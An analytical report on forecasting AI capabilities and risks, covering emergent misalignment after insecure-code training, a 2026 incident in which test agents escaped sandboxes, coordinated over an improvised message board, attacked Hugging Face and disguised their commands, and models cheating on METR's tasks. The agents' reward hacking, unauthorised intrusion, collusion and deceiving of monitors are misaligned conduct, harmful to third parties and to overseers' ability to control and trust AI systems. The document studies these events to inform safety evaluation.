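An ability would be especially hard to forecast if it appeared without warning. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues argued that some abilities do appear this way. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On some arithmetic tests, for instance, scores stayed close to zero as models got larger, then rose sharply at a certain size.

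In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from how researchers marked the tests. Suppose an answer has ten digits, and a model gets a mark only if all ten are right. If it gets each digit right half the time, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right about once in 1,000 attempts. At 80% per digit it succeeds 11% of the time, at 90% it succeeds 35% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 90% of the time. Its accuracy on single digits may improve smoothly while its marks go from almost zero to nearly perfect. When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave partial credit, many of the jumps disappeared.

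That explains the jumps, but they can still be harmful. A nurse reading a drug dose needs every digit to be right, and a burglar with nine digits of a ten-digit code can't get in. When a danger depends on getting everything right, forecasters need to predict the sudden jump in complete successes. They could do so from the smooth curve, but only if they measured the right underlying skill in advance and knew how good it had to be.

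In practice this has proved difficult. In later work with other colleagues, Schaeffer found that scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to predict partly because they depend on how a model distributes probability among the wrong answers. In 2025 Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reported in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* that results on specific tasks closely followed a simple trend in only 39% of the cases they examined, and that small changes to the set-up could change the trend completely. The original argument has also become harder to apply, because developers now improve models in ways other than making them larger, such as training them to reason at length before they answer. The jumps are better understood than they were in 2022, but nobody can reliably predict when a particular one will come.

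### Training on bad code

A forecast of a model's capabilities does not settle how it will behave. *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Jan Betley and colleagues, describes unexpected behaviour that they found by accident.

Researchers took GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, and trained it further on 6,000 short programming exchanges. In each one, a user asked for code and received an answer with an undisclosed security flaw. None of the exchanges was about politics, morality or AI. The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. It sometimes answered that AI should enslave people, suggested that the user try something dangerous, or named leading Nazis as good dinner guests.

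On eight questions the researchers had picked, about 20% of the modified model's answers were misaligned, while the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. On a broader set of questions they had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%, so 20% is not an estimate of how often such a model would misbehave in ordinary use.

To find the cause, they trained other copies of the model on different data. Copies trained on secure code behaved normally. So did copies trained on the same flawed code when the user in the training examples said it was for teaching a computer security class. The flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause the misbehaviour. One plausible explanation is that secretly giving people bad code fits a malicious character, and the training moved the model towards that character in general.

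Before publishing, Betley and his colleagues gave other researchers a long list of possible experimental results that included the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the remarks about Nazis and the hostility to humans. Asking people before they know the results is a much fairer test than asking them afterwards, when nearly everyone can think of a reason why the results were inevitable.

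Others have since found that the effect is common. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes experiments in which bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports had a similar effect on models from three other developers. It also distinguishes these models from jailbroken ones, which users have tricked into ignoring their safety training. A model with emergent misalignment may still refuse a plainly harmful request, so a developer who tests only for refusals could miss the misalignment.

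Researchers may now be able to predict some of this misbehaviour. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could partly predict how well aligned a model's answers to particular questions would be after the narrow training, using the numbers the model computed internally while reading a question before that training. They also found that some questions bring out much more misbehaviour than others. Researchers could therefore reduce this uncertainty, but they started only after somebody had discovered the effect by accident.

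### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It ran tens of thousands of agents, which are copies of a model that use tools to work through a task on their own. Each agent had to exploit a known flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string of characters called a flag. The tests used GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

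The agents ran in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had tested and validated the sandboxes, and had left out several safeguards that it uses in its products to measure everything the models could do. In its technical report, OpenAI says the controls reflected its "understanding of the threat at the time".

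The agents bypassed the isolation, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for much of the industry. They ran commands on 41 of its servers and copied four private collections of code. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and linked it to the intrusion the next day.

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reported that about 1,200 agents had found a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and looked mainly at one week of activity. OpenAI could remove confidential information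 from their report, but they stated that, except where noted, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But some had read the published description of the test, and their written reasoning assumed that an automatic scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. According to Wijk and colleagues, hundreds of agents broke into Hugging Face's computers mainly to look for clues about how to fool that scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make this check.

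Some agents wrote that the activity was unethical and left. Others noted that they had no permission to attack a real company but carried on. One agent held back until another posted "GO", which it treated as authorisation.

### What people had foreseen

Part of this was an old problem that AI researchers call reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without doing what its designers wanted. OpenAI recalls its own example from a decade earlier, a program that was supposed to win a boat race but instead kept circling to collect the same targets. OpenAI also knew that a model might try to get out of a sandbox, since preventing this is one reason to use a sandbox.

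OpenAI had specific warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an earlier run of the same test, where agents were again using an improvised message board, and the staff on duty advised that there was no need to stop it. The leaders who dealt with a related breach in early July did not know how significant the messages were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several such signs and failed to act on them.

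Other parts surprised specialists. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra, one of the three investigators, lists five things she had got wrong when she began. She had thought that a few agents had broken out separately, that the reported notes between agents might be a misunderstanding, and that the agents wanted to steal the answers. She had not expected agents to risk failing their own tasks to help the others, or to go to such lengths to disguise what they had done. In about 7% of the records the investigators examined, an agent had made it look as if it was running one command while it ran another.

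Cotra already knew that an attack had occurred and roughly who was involved, but she still pictured it wrongly. She had also forecast the previous year's test scores better than nearly everyone else, which suggests that skill at predicting what AI can do doesn't carry over very well to predicting how it will behave.

OpenAI described the incident as an outlier that required "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, models that hardly ever gave up, and messages that drew other agents away from their own tasks. Impossible tasks were not very rare. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board were among them. The combination was not new either, because in May agents stuck on tasks they couldn't complete had already started leaving notes for others.

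With so many agents, at least one is likely to show even rare behaviour. If each of 10,000 agents has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a way out, and their chances are independent, the probability that none does is about 1 in 22,000. In July they weren't independent, because one agent could tell the rest what it had found. A developer who had carefully measured a single agent's behaviour would have learned little about how the group would behave. In the terms Ord and colleagues use for safety arguments, the model of the situation left out something important.

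### Unimagined, unlikely or unguarded

Whether anyone had imagined these outcomes depends on how specifically we describe them. Researchers had long worried that training might give a model aims its developers didn't intend, and emergent misalignment is an example. But hardly anyone seems to have thought that a few thousand samples of faulty code could make a model praise Nazis. This was close to true unawareness, since the surveyed researchers considered the possibility only because Betley and his colleagues had listed it.

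The attack on Hugging Face is different. Any reasonable list of dangers in 2026 would have included an AI system escaping from its sandbox to cheat on a test, though probably not hundreds of agents forming teams to fool a check that doesn't exist. OpenAI didn't need to predict those details to prevent the attack. It already had software that reads models' written reasoning and looks for misbehaviour, and ran it on many training runs but not on these tests. OpenAI believes the present version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but that estimate benefits from hindsight, because the company has since improved the software at spotting this kind of behaviour. Even without hindsight, the staff who saw the message board in May and June could have switched off the test.

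The incident therefore supports the idea that a safeguard can block routes to disaster that nobody has listed, as long as it is turned on. It also counts against confident reassurance. In June 2026 an engineer could have argued that OpenAI's agents would not attack another company, because OpenAI had tested the sandbox and each agent was working alone. Both reasons would have sounded sensible, but the second was already false.

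## How much danger can testing rule out?

OpenAI had tested the sandboxes that its agents escaped from in July 2026. Developers also test the models themselves and usually publish a long list of results with each release. A single failed test can reveal a danger, but a series of passed tests supports a weaker claim than people tend to assume. For the simplest kind of test, anyone can calculate how strong that claim is.

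### Counting clean tests

Suppose a developer asks a model 300 questions and none of the answers is dangerous. If the model gave dangerous answers 1% of the time, and each question were an independent trial, the chance of 300 safe answers in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So either the rate of dangerous answers is below about 1% or the developer was rather lucky. Statisticians call 1% the 95% upper confidence bound on that rate.

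The same reasoning works for any number of tests. Let p be the chance of a failure in one test and n the number of tests. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np is about 3, and

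p ≈ 3/n

If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, the rule of three puts the upper bound on its failure rate at about 3/n, with 95% confidence. After 1,000 such tests, the bound is 0.3%, which allows up to 3,000 failures a day if people use the system a million times a day. Supporting a claim of less than one failure in a million uses takes about three million tests without a failure. For 99% confidence, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.6.

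Drug researchers have discussed the rule since at least 1975. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for trials in which no patient had a suspected side effect, and advises reviewers to check how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. If 3,000 patients took a drug and none had a seizure, the drug might still cause seizures in up to one patient in 1,000, or it might never cause them. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can make a side effect not seen in trials look more common than it is, because 3/n is an upper limit, not an estimate.

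The rule requires a great deal of testing when a single failure would be catastrophic. Suppose people will use a system N times, and we want the chance of even one catastrophic failure to be below 1 in 1,000. The failure rate per use must then be below 1 in 1,000N. To support that claim, the developer would need 3,000N tests without a failure, which is 3,000 times the number of times people will ever use the system.

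### A million years of testing

Aircraft engineers have faced this problem for decades. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for an average of about 10 billion hours before failing, so an engineer testing a single copy should expect to wait about 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the expected wait would still be 114 years, and one failure is too few to measure the rate well.

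A target like that is reasonable. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that if a flight computer fails dangerously once in a billion hours on average, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. An aircraft also has several critical systems, and each adds to the risk.

Engineers can also fix each fault they find and project the improvement forward. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from a real program. It still failed on 98% of inputs after engineers removed one fault, but on less than 0.1% after they removed six. At that rate of improvement, the program would have reached the target after they removed 23 faults, but finding the last one would have taken about 340,000 years of testing. The faults that cause the most failures usually turn up first, so each later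 one takes longer to find and causes fewer failures. Littlewood and Strigini mention data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

They also calculated how likely a program is to keep running without failure when all we know is that it hasn't failed so far. If it has run for 1,000 hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is 1,000/(1,000 + t). That is 50% for another 1,000 hours and 10% for another 9,000. For a 50% chance of another billion hours without failure, it would first have to run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

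An observer who already has good reason to trust the program can be more optimistic. But Littlewood and Strigini found that if observers can test a program for only 1,000 hours and need it to have an even chance of running a million hours without failure, they practically have to believe that it does before the test begins. Most of their confidence comes from that earlier belief, which needs a scientific basis of its own.

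A developer's record is evidence that its next model will be safe, but weaker evidence than one might hope. If we start with no opinion about a company's methods and its first n products are all successes, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next one succeeds at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten safe models, that leaves a 1 in 12 chance that the eleventh is unsafe. Even this may be too optimistic, because it assumes that the eleventh model is like the first ten.

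Critical software can still be reliable. Bell's telephone switches in the United States ran complex software and were reportedly out of service for no more than three minutes a year, until a large outage in January 1990. The company could show this because it had many switches and kept records for years. People can establish very high reliability this way for a product whose failures are survivable.

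AI developers have an advantage over aircraft engineers because they can easily copy a model and run the copies side by side. A thousand copies could complete three million one-minute conversations in 50 hours. If each test took a day, three million tests would take them more than eight years. Butler and Finelli also point out that someone has to check whether each answer was right. At one minute per conversation, one person would need about 25 years of full-time work to check three million. A developer can have another AI model do the checking, but then the result depends on how often that model misses a failure.

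### What the calculation takes for granted

All of these figures hold only if the tests are a fair sample of how people will use the system. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and they knew of no way to use results from one site to predict reliability at the other. The problem is worse when somebody is trying to cause a failure. A thousand random guesses may fail to open a safe that a burglar could open by listening to the lock. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that people who attacked the company's new filters against jailbreaking, some of them for a reward, found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks. Anthropic fixed those, but an attacker could still succeed with a single jailbreak that nobody had reported.

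The calculation also assumes that the system stays the same. If a programmer fixes a fault after a million clean tests, the fix may introduce a worse one, so those tests are weaker evidence that the new version is safe. AI developers often change their models and what the models are connected to. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), language models were essentially chat programs in September 2023, but they can now browse the web, run code and operate computers. Testing a model that can only write text provides little evidence of what the same model would do with a bank's password.

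To find out what a model can do, testers also have to bring out its full ability. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought it was unlikely to have underestimated the models by much. But several attempts can make a large difference. A model that succeeds at a task one time in ten will probably fail a single test, but over 20 independent attempts it has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

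Finally, a tester has to assume that the system behaves the same way in tests as in use, which may be false if the system can distinguish the two.

### One model, three scores

In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models OpenAI was running when its agents attacked Hugging Face the following month. METR wanted to measure the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

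GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same basic set-up. On one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. On others it hid code in its early submissions to find out how METR's software would mark the final one. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| How METR treated cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
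|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | over 270 hours | not stated |

The upper end of the middle interval is about five and a half years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

Every way of scoring a task on which a model cheated has a drawback. Counting it as a failure may understate the model's ability, since the model might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving it out left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The right choice also depends on the danger being assessed, because cheating can be evidence that a model is able to hack without showing that it could replace a programmer.

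METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not make fully automated AI research possible, and that the model was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on scores from other tests, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which made a sudden leap far beyond other models unlikely. The argument is reasonable, but the test METR set out to run contributed little to it.

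METR was also somewhat reassured by how easy the misbehaviour was to see, since this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would catch something worse. It added that it could become more worried if future models seemed to misbehave much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

### Showing that a model can't

Developers can rule out some dangers without running three million tests. Nobody needs to hear a thousand attempts at a concerto to conclude that someone who can't read music isn't about to perform one. Similarly, a model that fails at the easy parts of a dangerous task is very unlikely to complete the whole task. Developers usually rely on this reasoning when they say they have ruled out a danger.

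In early 2025 Anthropic judged that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was far enough below its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to need only the company's basic safeguards. A model reaches that threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use such weapons. Anthropic later reached a similar conclusion about Claude Sonnet 4, which had improved only modestly on the relevant tests.

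Developers can also rule out a danger by comparing a model with a stronger one. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) ruled out that Claude Sonnet 5 had crossed its threshold for automating AI research, because it did worse than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated test. This saves a lot of work, but it shows that Sonnet 5 is below the threshold only if Mythos 5 is too, so the evidence about Mythos 5 has to support both conclusions.

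In each case, the company ruled out one ability in one model, judged against its own threshold. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May 2026 to better match the danger it had in mind. Such changes may be justified, but anyone comparing findings from before and after one should check that they refer to the same threshold.

### The zone of ambiguity

Arguments from inability weaken as models improve. By May 2025, Claude Opus 4 was clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet at some of the tasks Anthropic uses as stand-ins for weapons work. Some outside specialists who tried to get dangerous help from it said its performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tested before. Anthropic could therefore no longer show that the model was far below the threshold. It noted that determining a model's status takes longer as the model gets closer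 to the threshold.

In February 2026 Anthropic called this condition a "zone of ambiguity". Its models now passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to make a strong case that the risk was high. Anthropic had hoped that its thresholds would help companies and governments agree about the risks, but it concluded that this mostly had not happened.

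The same thing was happening with AI research, as Anthropic found when it judged Claude Opus 4.6 against its research threshold. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reviews the company's published evidence. In one test, the model had to make a program run faster, and Anthropic set the threshold at a 100-fold improvement. The model achieved 427-fold in one experimental set-up. According to the post, Anthropic's conclusion then rested mainly on an internal survey of 16 people and general impressions.

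People who work with a model every day may well know things about it that a test would miss. Someone who has watched it lose track of a long project has good reason to doubt that it could replace a researcher. But their judgment is hard for others to check, and they may not have tried to get the most out of the model.

### A laboratory trial with beginners

The obvious way to resolve the ambiguity over biology is to measure whether AI helps people in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind, which Anthropic supported. In the summer of 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks to work through five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 participants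 to have access to the leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to have the internet alone. The researchers who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

Three of the tasks formed the core of the process. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three, so the trial found no sign that AI helped people to finish. There were signs, however, that it helped them make progress. People with AI had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, they were also more likely to reach the step. On growing cells, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it, although a difference that large could plausibly be chance.

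After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this sort, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore consistent with AI having reduced the success rate or more than doubled it. But it is evidence against the idea that mid-2025 models could turn ordinary beginners into virologists, since that would require a much larger effect.

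The trial had less statistical power than its organisers had planned, because so few people completed the core tasks. The organisers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete them. At the actual completion rates, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. Suppose a reader initially thought it equally likely that AI doubled the odds and that it made no difference. If the trial had a 5% chance of a false alarm, a null result should lower the reader's credence in the doubling only from 50% to about 40%.

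Results on computer-based biology tasks were quite different. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to AI raised beginners' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. A developer who relied on such tests alone would probably overestimate how much the models helped in a laboratory. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

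Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Most participants were undergraduates with four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. A trial of this kind also measures the average effect on ordinary people, but the danger may come from a few unusually persistent ones. The trial could also overstate the danger, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and its materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

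The models were out of date by the time the results came out. Two new ones appeared during the trial, and Hong and colleagues published about six months after it ended. Anthropic gives this as one reason such trials leave it uncertain. A trial can still be used to predict how much the next generation will help, but only with an assumption about how quickly the effect grows.

### From "cannot rule out" to "Critical"

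In August 2026, after a few days of internal tests and advice from experts, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High, the level below Critical.

Over the next three weeks, OpenAI collected evidence of a different kind. Astra scored 100% on a test of whether it could write attacks for known software flaws. The model might have seen some of those flaws in its training data, which made the result hard to interpret, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During this test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had known about. In other tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected web browser and ran commands on the host computer. It also gained full control of a well-protected operating system, starting from an ordinary user's account.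 OpenAI says these results together led it to designate Astra as Critical.

A few successes were enough to show that Astra had the ability, but no number of failures would quite have shown that it lacked it. Similarly, someone who has watched a locksmith fail to open a safe for an hour doesn't know whether he would have succeeded with another hour or a better drill. A developer who keeps looking for an ability in a strong model often ends up either demonstrating it or remaining uncertain.

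OpenAI's statement in August gave no probability, so people who put the chance at 5% and people who put it at 95% could equally have agreed with it. OpenAI also wasn't predicting a catastrophe. For one to happen, somebody would still have to use the ability for harm, or the model would have to act without permission, and the attack would have to get past the safeguards and the defenders.

How often a company says it can't rule out a danger also depends on how much evidence it demands. A company with very strict standards will sometimes be unable to rule out a danger in a harmless model, and a company that ran no tests could truthfully say that it couldn't rule out anything. So if one developer issues these warnings and another doesn't, the second may have safer models, or it may just demand less evidence.

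OpenAI also tested Astra's behavior on the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the attack on Hugging Face, checking whether the model would try to break into the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. This looks like an improvement, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of tests, and without it nobody can apply the rule of three. With 100 tests, the true rate could be as high as 3%, and 10,000 agents in the same situation might make 300 attempts. With 10,000 tests, they might make three.

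### Companies that mark their own work

Developers choose which dangers to test for, which tests to use, where to put the threshold and how much evidence is enough, even though they lose money if the results delay a release. People would not normally let a brake manufacturer set and judge its own safety tests this way.

*When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* raises a problem that brake makers don't have. Under time pressure, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to fix faults in the software for testing Claude Opus 4.6. The company acknowledged that a misaligned model could in principle influence its tests this way, but it had found no evidence that the model had dangerous goals. The post calls this reasoning circular, because the evidence came partly from tests that the model might have influenced. The objection is fair for those tests, but it would be weaker if some of the evidence came from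 tests the model had never touched.

In the developers' defence, they know their models best, and they have published conclusions that were bad for business. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, and it limited access to the ability it had warned about. Calling a model dangerously powerful may also be a way to advertise it, but that motive doesn't explain the limits on access.

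Outside testing is an obvious remedy, and METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how far it had progressed by mid-2026. OpenAI gave METR access to the model's unedited reasoning and to a version without some of the usual restrictions. In return, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to review and approve what METR published. METR understood that they would check only for confidential information, and said it had not changed any conclusions because of the review. But it acknowledged that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on private information, and told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

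Outsiders can check a company's warnings about its model more easily than its reassurances. If a company says that its model can break into a browser, it can give the attack to the browser's makers, who can try it themselves. If it says that the model can't, there is no attack to try. Outsiders then need to know how hard the company looked for one, and checking that requires much the same access to the model as the company had.

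## Do the arguments that AI poses no catastrophic risk justify confidence?

A developer's tests cover one model at a time. Some prominent people make the much broader claim that AI will not cause a catastrophe, and they support it with general arguments instead of test results. A few say that a catastrophe is practically impossible, while others say only that it is unlikely or unproven.

### Language models as a dead end

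Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's best-known prize, for work on the neural networks that most modern AI uses. He thinks the leading AI companies have chosen the wrong method by building mainly large language models, which learn by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text. According to Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine”* (2026), he told an audience in Paris that September that these models are very limited and not a viable path to human-like intelligence.

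One of his reasons is that a young child takes in far more data than a large model. In TIME's *Meta's AI Chief Yann LeCun on AGI, Open-Source, and AI Risk*, an interview from January 2024, he estimated that a large model learns from about 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 20 megabytes a second, so the child has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes, roughly 50 times as much. LeCun thinks a machine also needs to learn how the world works by watching it. But people blind from birth get almost none of those bytes and grow up just as intelligent, so the amount of visual data can't be the whole explanation.

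The uneven abilities of current systems give him some support, since an AI that gets a perfect score at the Mathematical Olympiad may be unable to organise a birthday party. But he also said in 2024 that language models can't really reason and can plan only the kinds of things their developers trained them on. Those claims became harder to believe in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped their sandboxes and organised an attack on a real company.

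Even if LeCun is right that language models will never match people in every ability, they might still be dangerous, because breaking into computers or helping someone make a virus takes only some human abilities. One of Sandberg's conditions for a reassuring impossibility is that it must be relevant to the danger, and this one may not be. LeCun is also trying to build systems without this limit. Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026) reports that AMI Labs, the company he started after leaving Meta, has raised $1.03 billion to build "world models", which would predict the results of possible actions and choose between them. He hopes this will lead to much more intelligent systems, "perhaps all the way to human intelligence", though not next year.

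Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, makes a similar argument about a more extreme kind of AI. TechRadar quotes him saying he sees no researchers with "any reasonable ability to create god AI", meaning a system that fully understands human language, molecules, proteins and physics. A far less capable AI system could still help to kill millions of people.

If LeCun is right about language models, AGI will probably arrive later than many companies expect. That would give people more time to prepare, but it would not make AGI safe.

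### Machines that people design

LeCun's broader argument for reassurance is that people decide how AI works. *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte* (2026) summarises his view that the urge to dominate comes from human evolution and is not a consequence of intelligence. He expects AI systems to pursue specific objectives within built-in guardrails, so he considers the chance of an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, to be close to zero, though he does not claim that one is impossible.

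In 2023 he compared asking how to make human-level AI safe to asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. According to Voonze's *Godfather of AI says warnings that it's a threat to humanity are "ridiculous"*, he pointed out that nobody had invented turbojets yet and that they eventually became extremely reliable. He added that if people realise an AI system isn't safe, "you just don't build it".

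Jet aircraft became very safe partly because investigators learned from crashes. In 1954 two British Comet airliners broke up in the air within three months, killing 56 people. Investigators put a Comet in a tank and pumped water in and out of its cabin until the metal cracked, which showed that repeated pressure changes weakened it. Designers of later airliners used this finding. People can improve a technology this way if its worst accidents kill dozens of people and leave everyone else able to investigate. LeCun would need a reason to think that the worst accident with AGI will be this limited.

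Developers also don't design today's models the way engineers design an engine. After a little training on faulty code, GPT-4o recommended Nazis as dinner guests, which nobody at OpenAI had intended. LeCun could fairly reply that this is a weakness of language models, and that systems with explicit objectives would be easier to control. But nobody has built such a system with human-level intelligence, so nobody has been able to check. An explicit objective can also go wrong, as it did when OpenAI's boat-racing program circled for points instead of finishing the race.

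A machine with no urge to dominate can still take control of things that belong to other people if control is useful for its aim. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were mostly looking for clues about how to fool a scorer, and as far as the investigators could tell, they had no interest in power for its own sake. The break-in was far less serious than taking over a country, but it is evidence that a system can exceed its limits without a drive to dominate.

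*Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei* (De Agostini, 2026) reports a different view of the same incident from LeCun, who says that the agents did exactly what people had asked of them, that OpenAI's sandboxes were full of holes, and that such incidents are entirely preventable. He has a point about prevention, since OpenAI already had monitoring software it could have switched on. But his claim that the agents did exactly what they were asked is weaker, because OpenAI had asked them to exploit a flaw in a test program, and some of them wrote that they had no permission to attack a real company.

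LeCun's criticism of the developers also weakens his own reassurance. He thinks several AI laboratories don't understand cybersecurity well enough to build a proper sandbox, yet they are among those who are supposed to make AI controllable. "You just don't build it" requires people to recognise a danger in advance and then hold back, but OpenAI's staff saw an improvised message board in June and let the test continue. LeCun gives good reasons to think that people could build safe AI, but confidence that they will requires evidence about how companies behave under pressure.

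### Technology that spreads slowly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, rely less on the good sense of developers. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did, because after a method is invented, companies have to turn it into products, and then workers, managers and regulators have to change what they do. Factory owners took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electric motors because they had to rearrange their buildings around them.

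Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish what an AI system can do from the power it has. A program that could design a drug trial can't run one until somebody gives it patients, money and legal permission. They expect organisations to give AI important work only after it has proved reliable at less important work, which would expose many faults before they could do much harm. LeCun made a related remark in May 2026, saying there is "nothing qualitatively different" between this technological revolution and earlier ones, although he was talking about jobs (Angelo, 2026).

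There is good evidence for this kind of friction. In the laboratory trial, beginners with access to AI were no more likely to finish the core tasks than those without it, perhaps partly because handling cells takes practice that a chatbot can't supply. A model that could plan a virus perfectly would still need the right materials and a person or robot to do the physical work.

But friction mostly slows people who follow the rules. A hospital may spend three years checking a diagnostic program that a criminal could use the same evening they stole it. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face before any customer had adopted them, during a test in which the company had turned off some safeguards. An AI developer can also use its newest model in its own research months before releasing it, so slow adoption elsewhere is a poor guide to what happens inside the company.

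Narayanan and Kapoor answer that attackers face obstacles too, and that the best defences are often outside the model. An email filter, for instance, can stop a fraudulent message whether a person or an AI wrote it. The argument is convincing for email fraud, where a missed message costs somebody money and the filter's makers can improve it the next day. It is less convincing for a new virus, because one release could start a pandemic and a vaccine takes months.

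The two authors don't claim to have ruled out a catastrophe. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero. If they are right about how slowly AI spreads, governments will have more time to notice problems, and many catastrophes will be harder to cause. The argument would fail for any catastrophe that a few people, or a few thousand copies of a model, could cause without waiting for society to adopt anything.

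### "Not grounded on science"

In September 2026 the journalist Ezra Klein asked Huang about the 10 to 20% chance of AI causing societal collapse estimated by Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Huang called the figure "not grounded on science" and said that coming from a scientist didn't make it scientific. Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech* quotes Hussein Abbass, a computing professor in Canberra, telling the news agency AFP that percentage predictions of doom are "absolutely unscientific".

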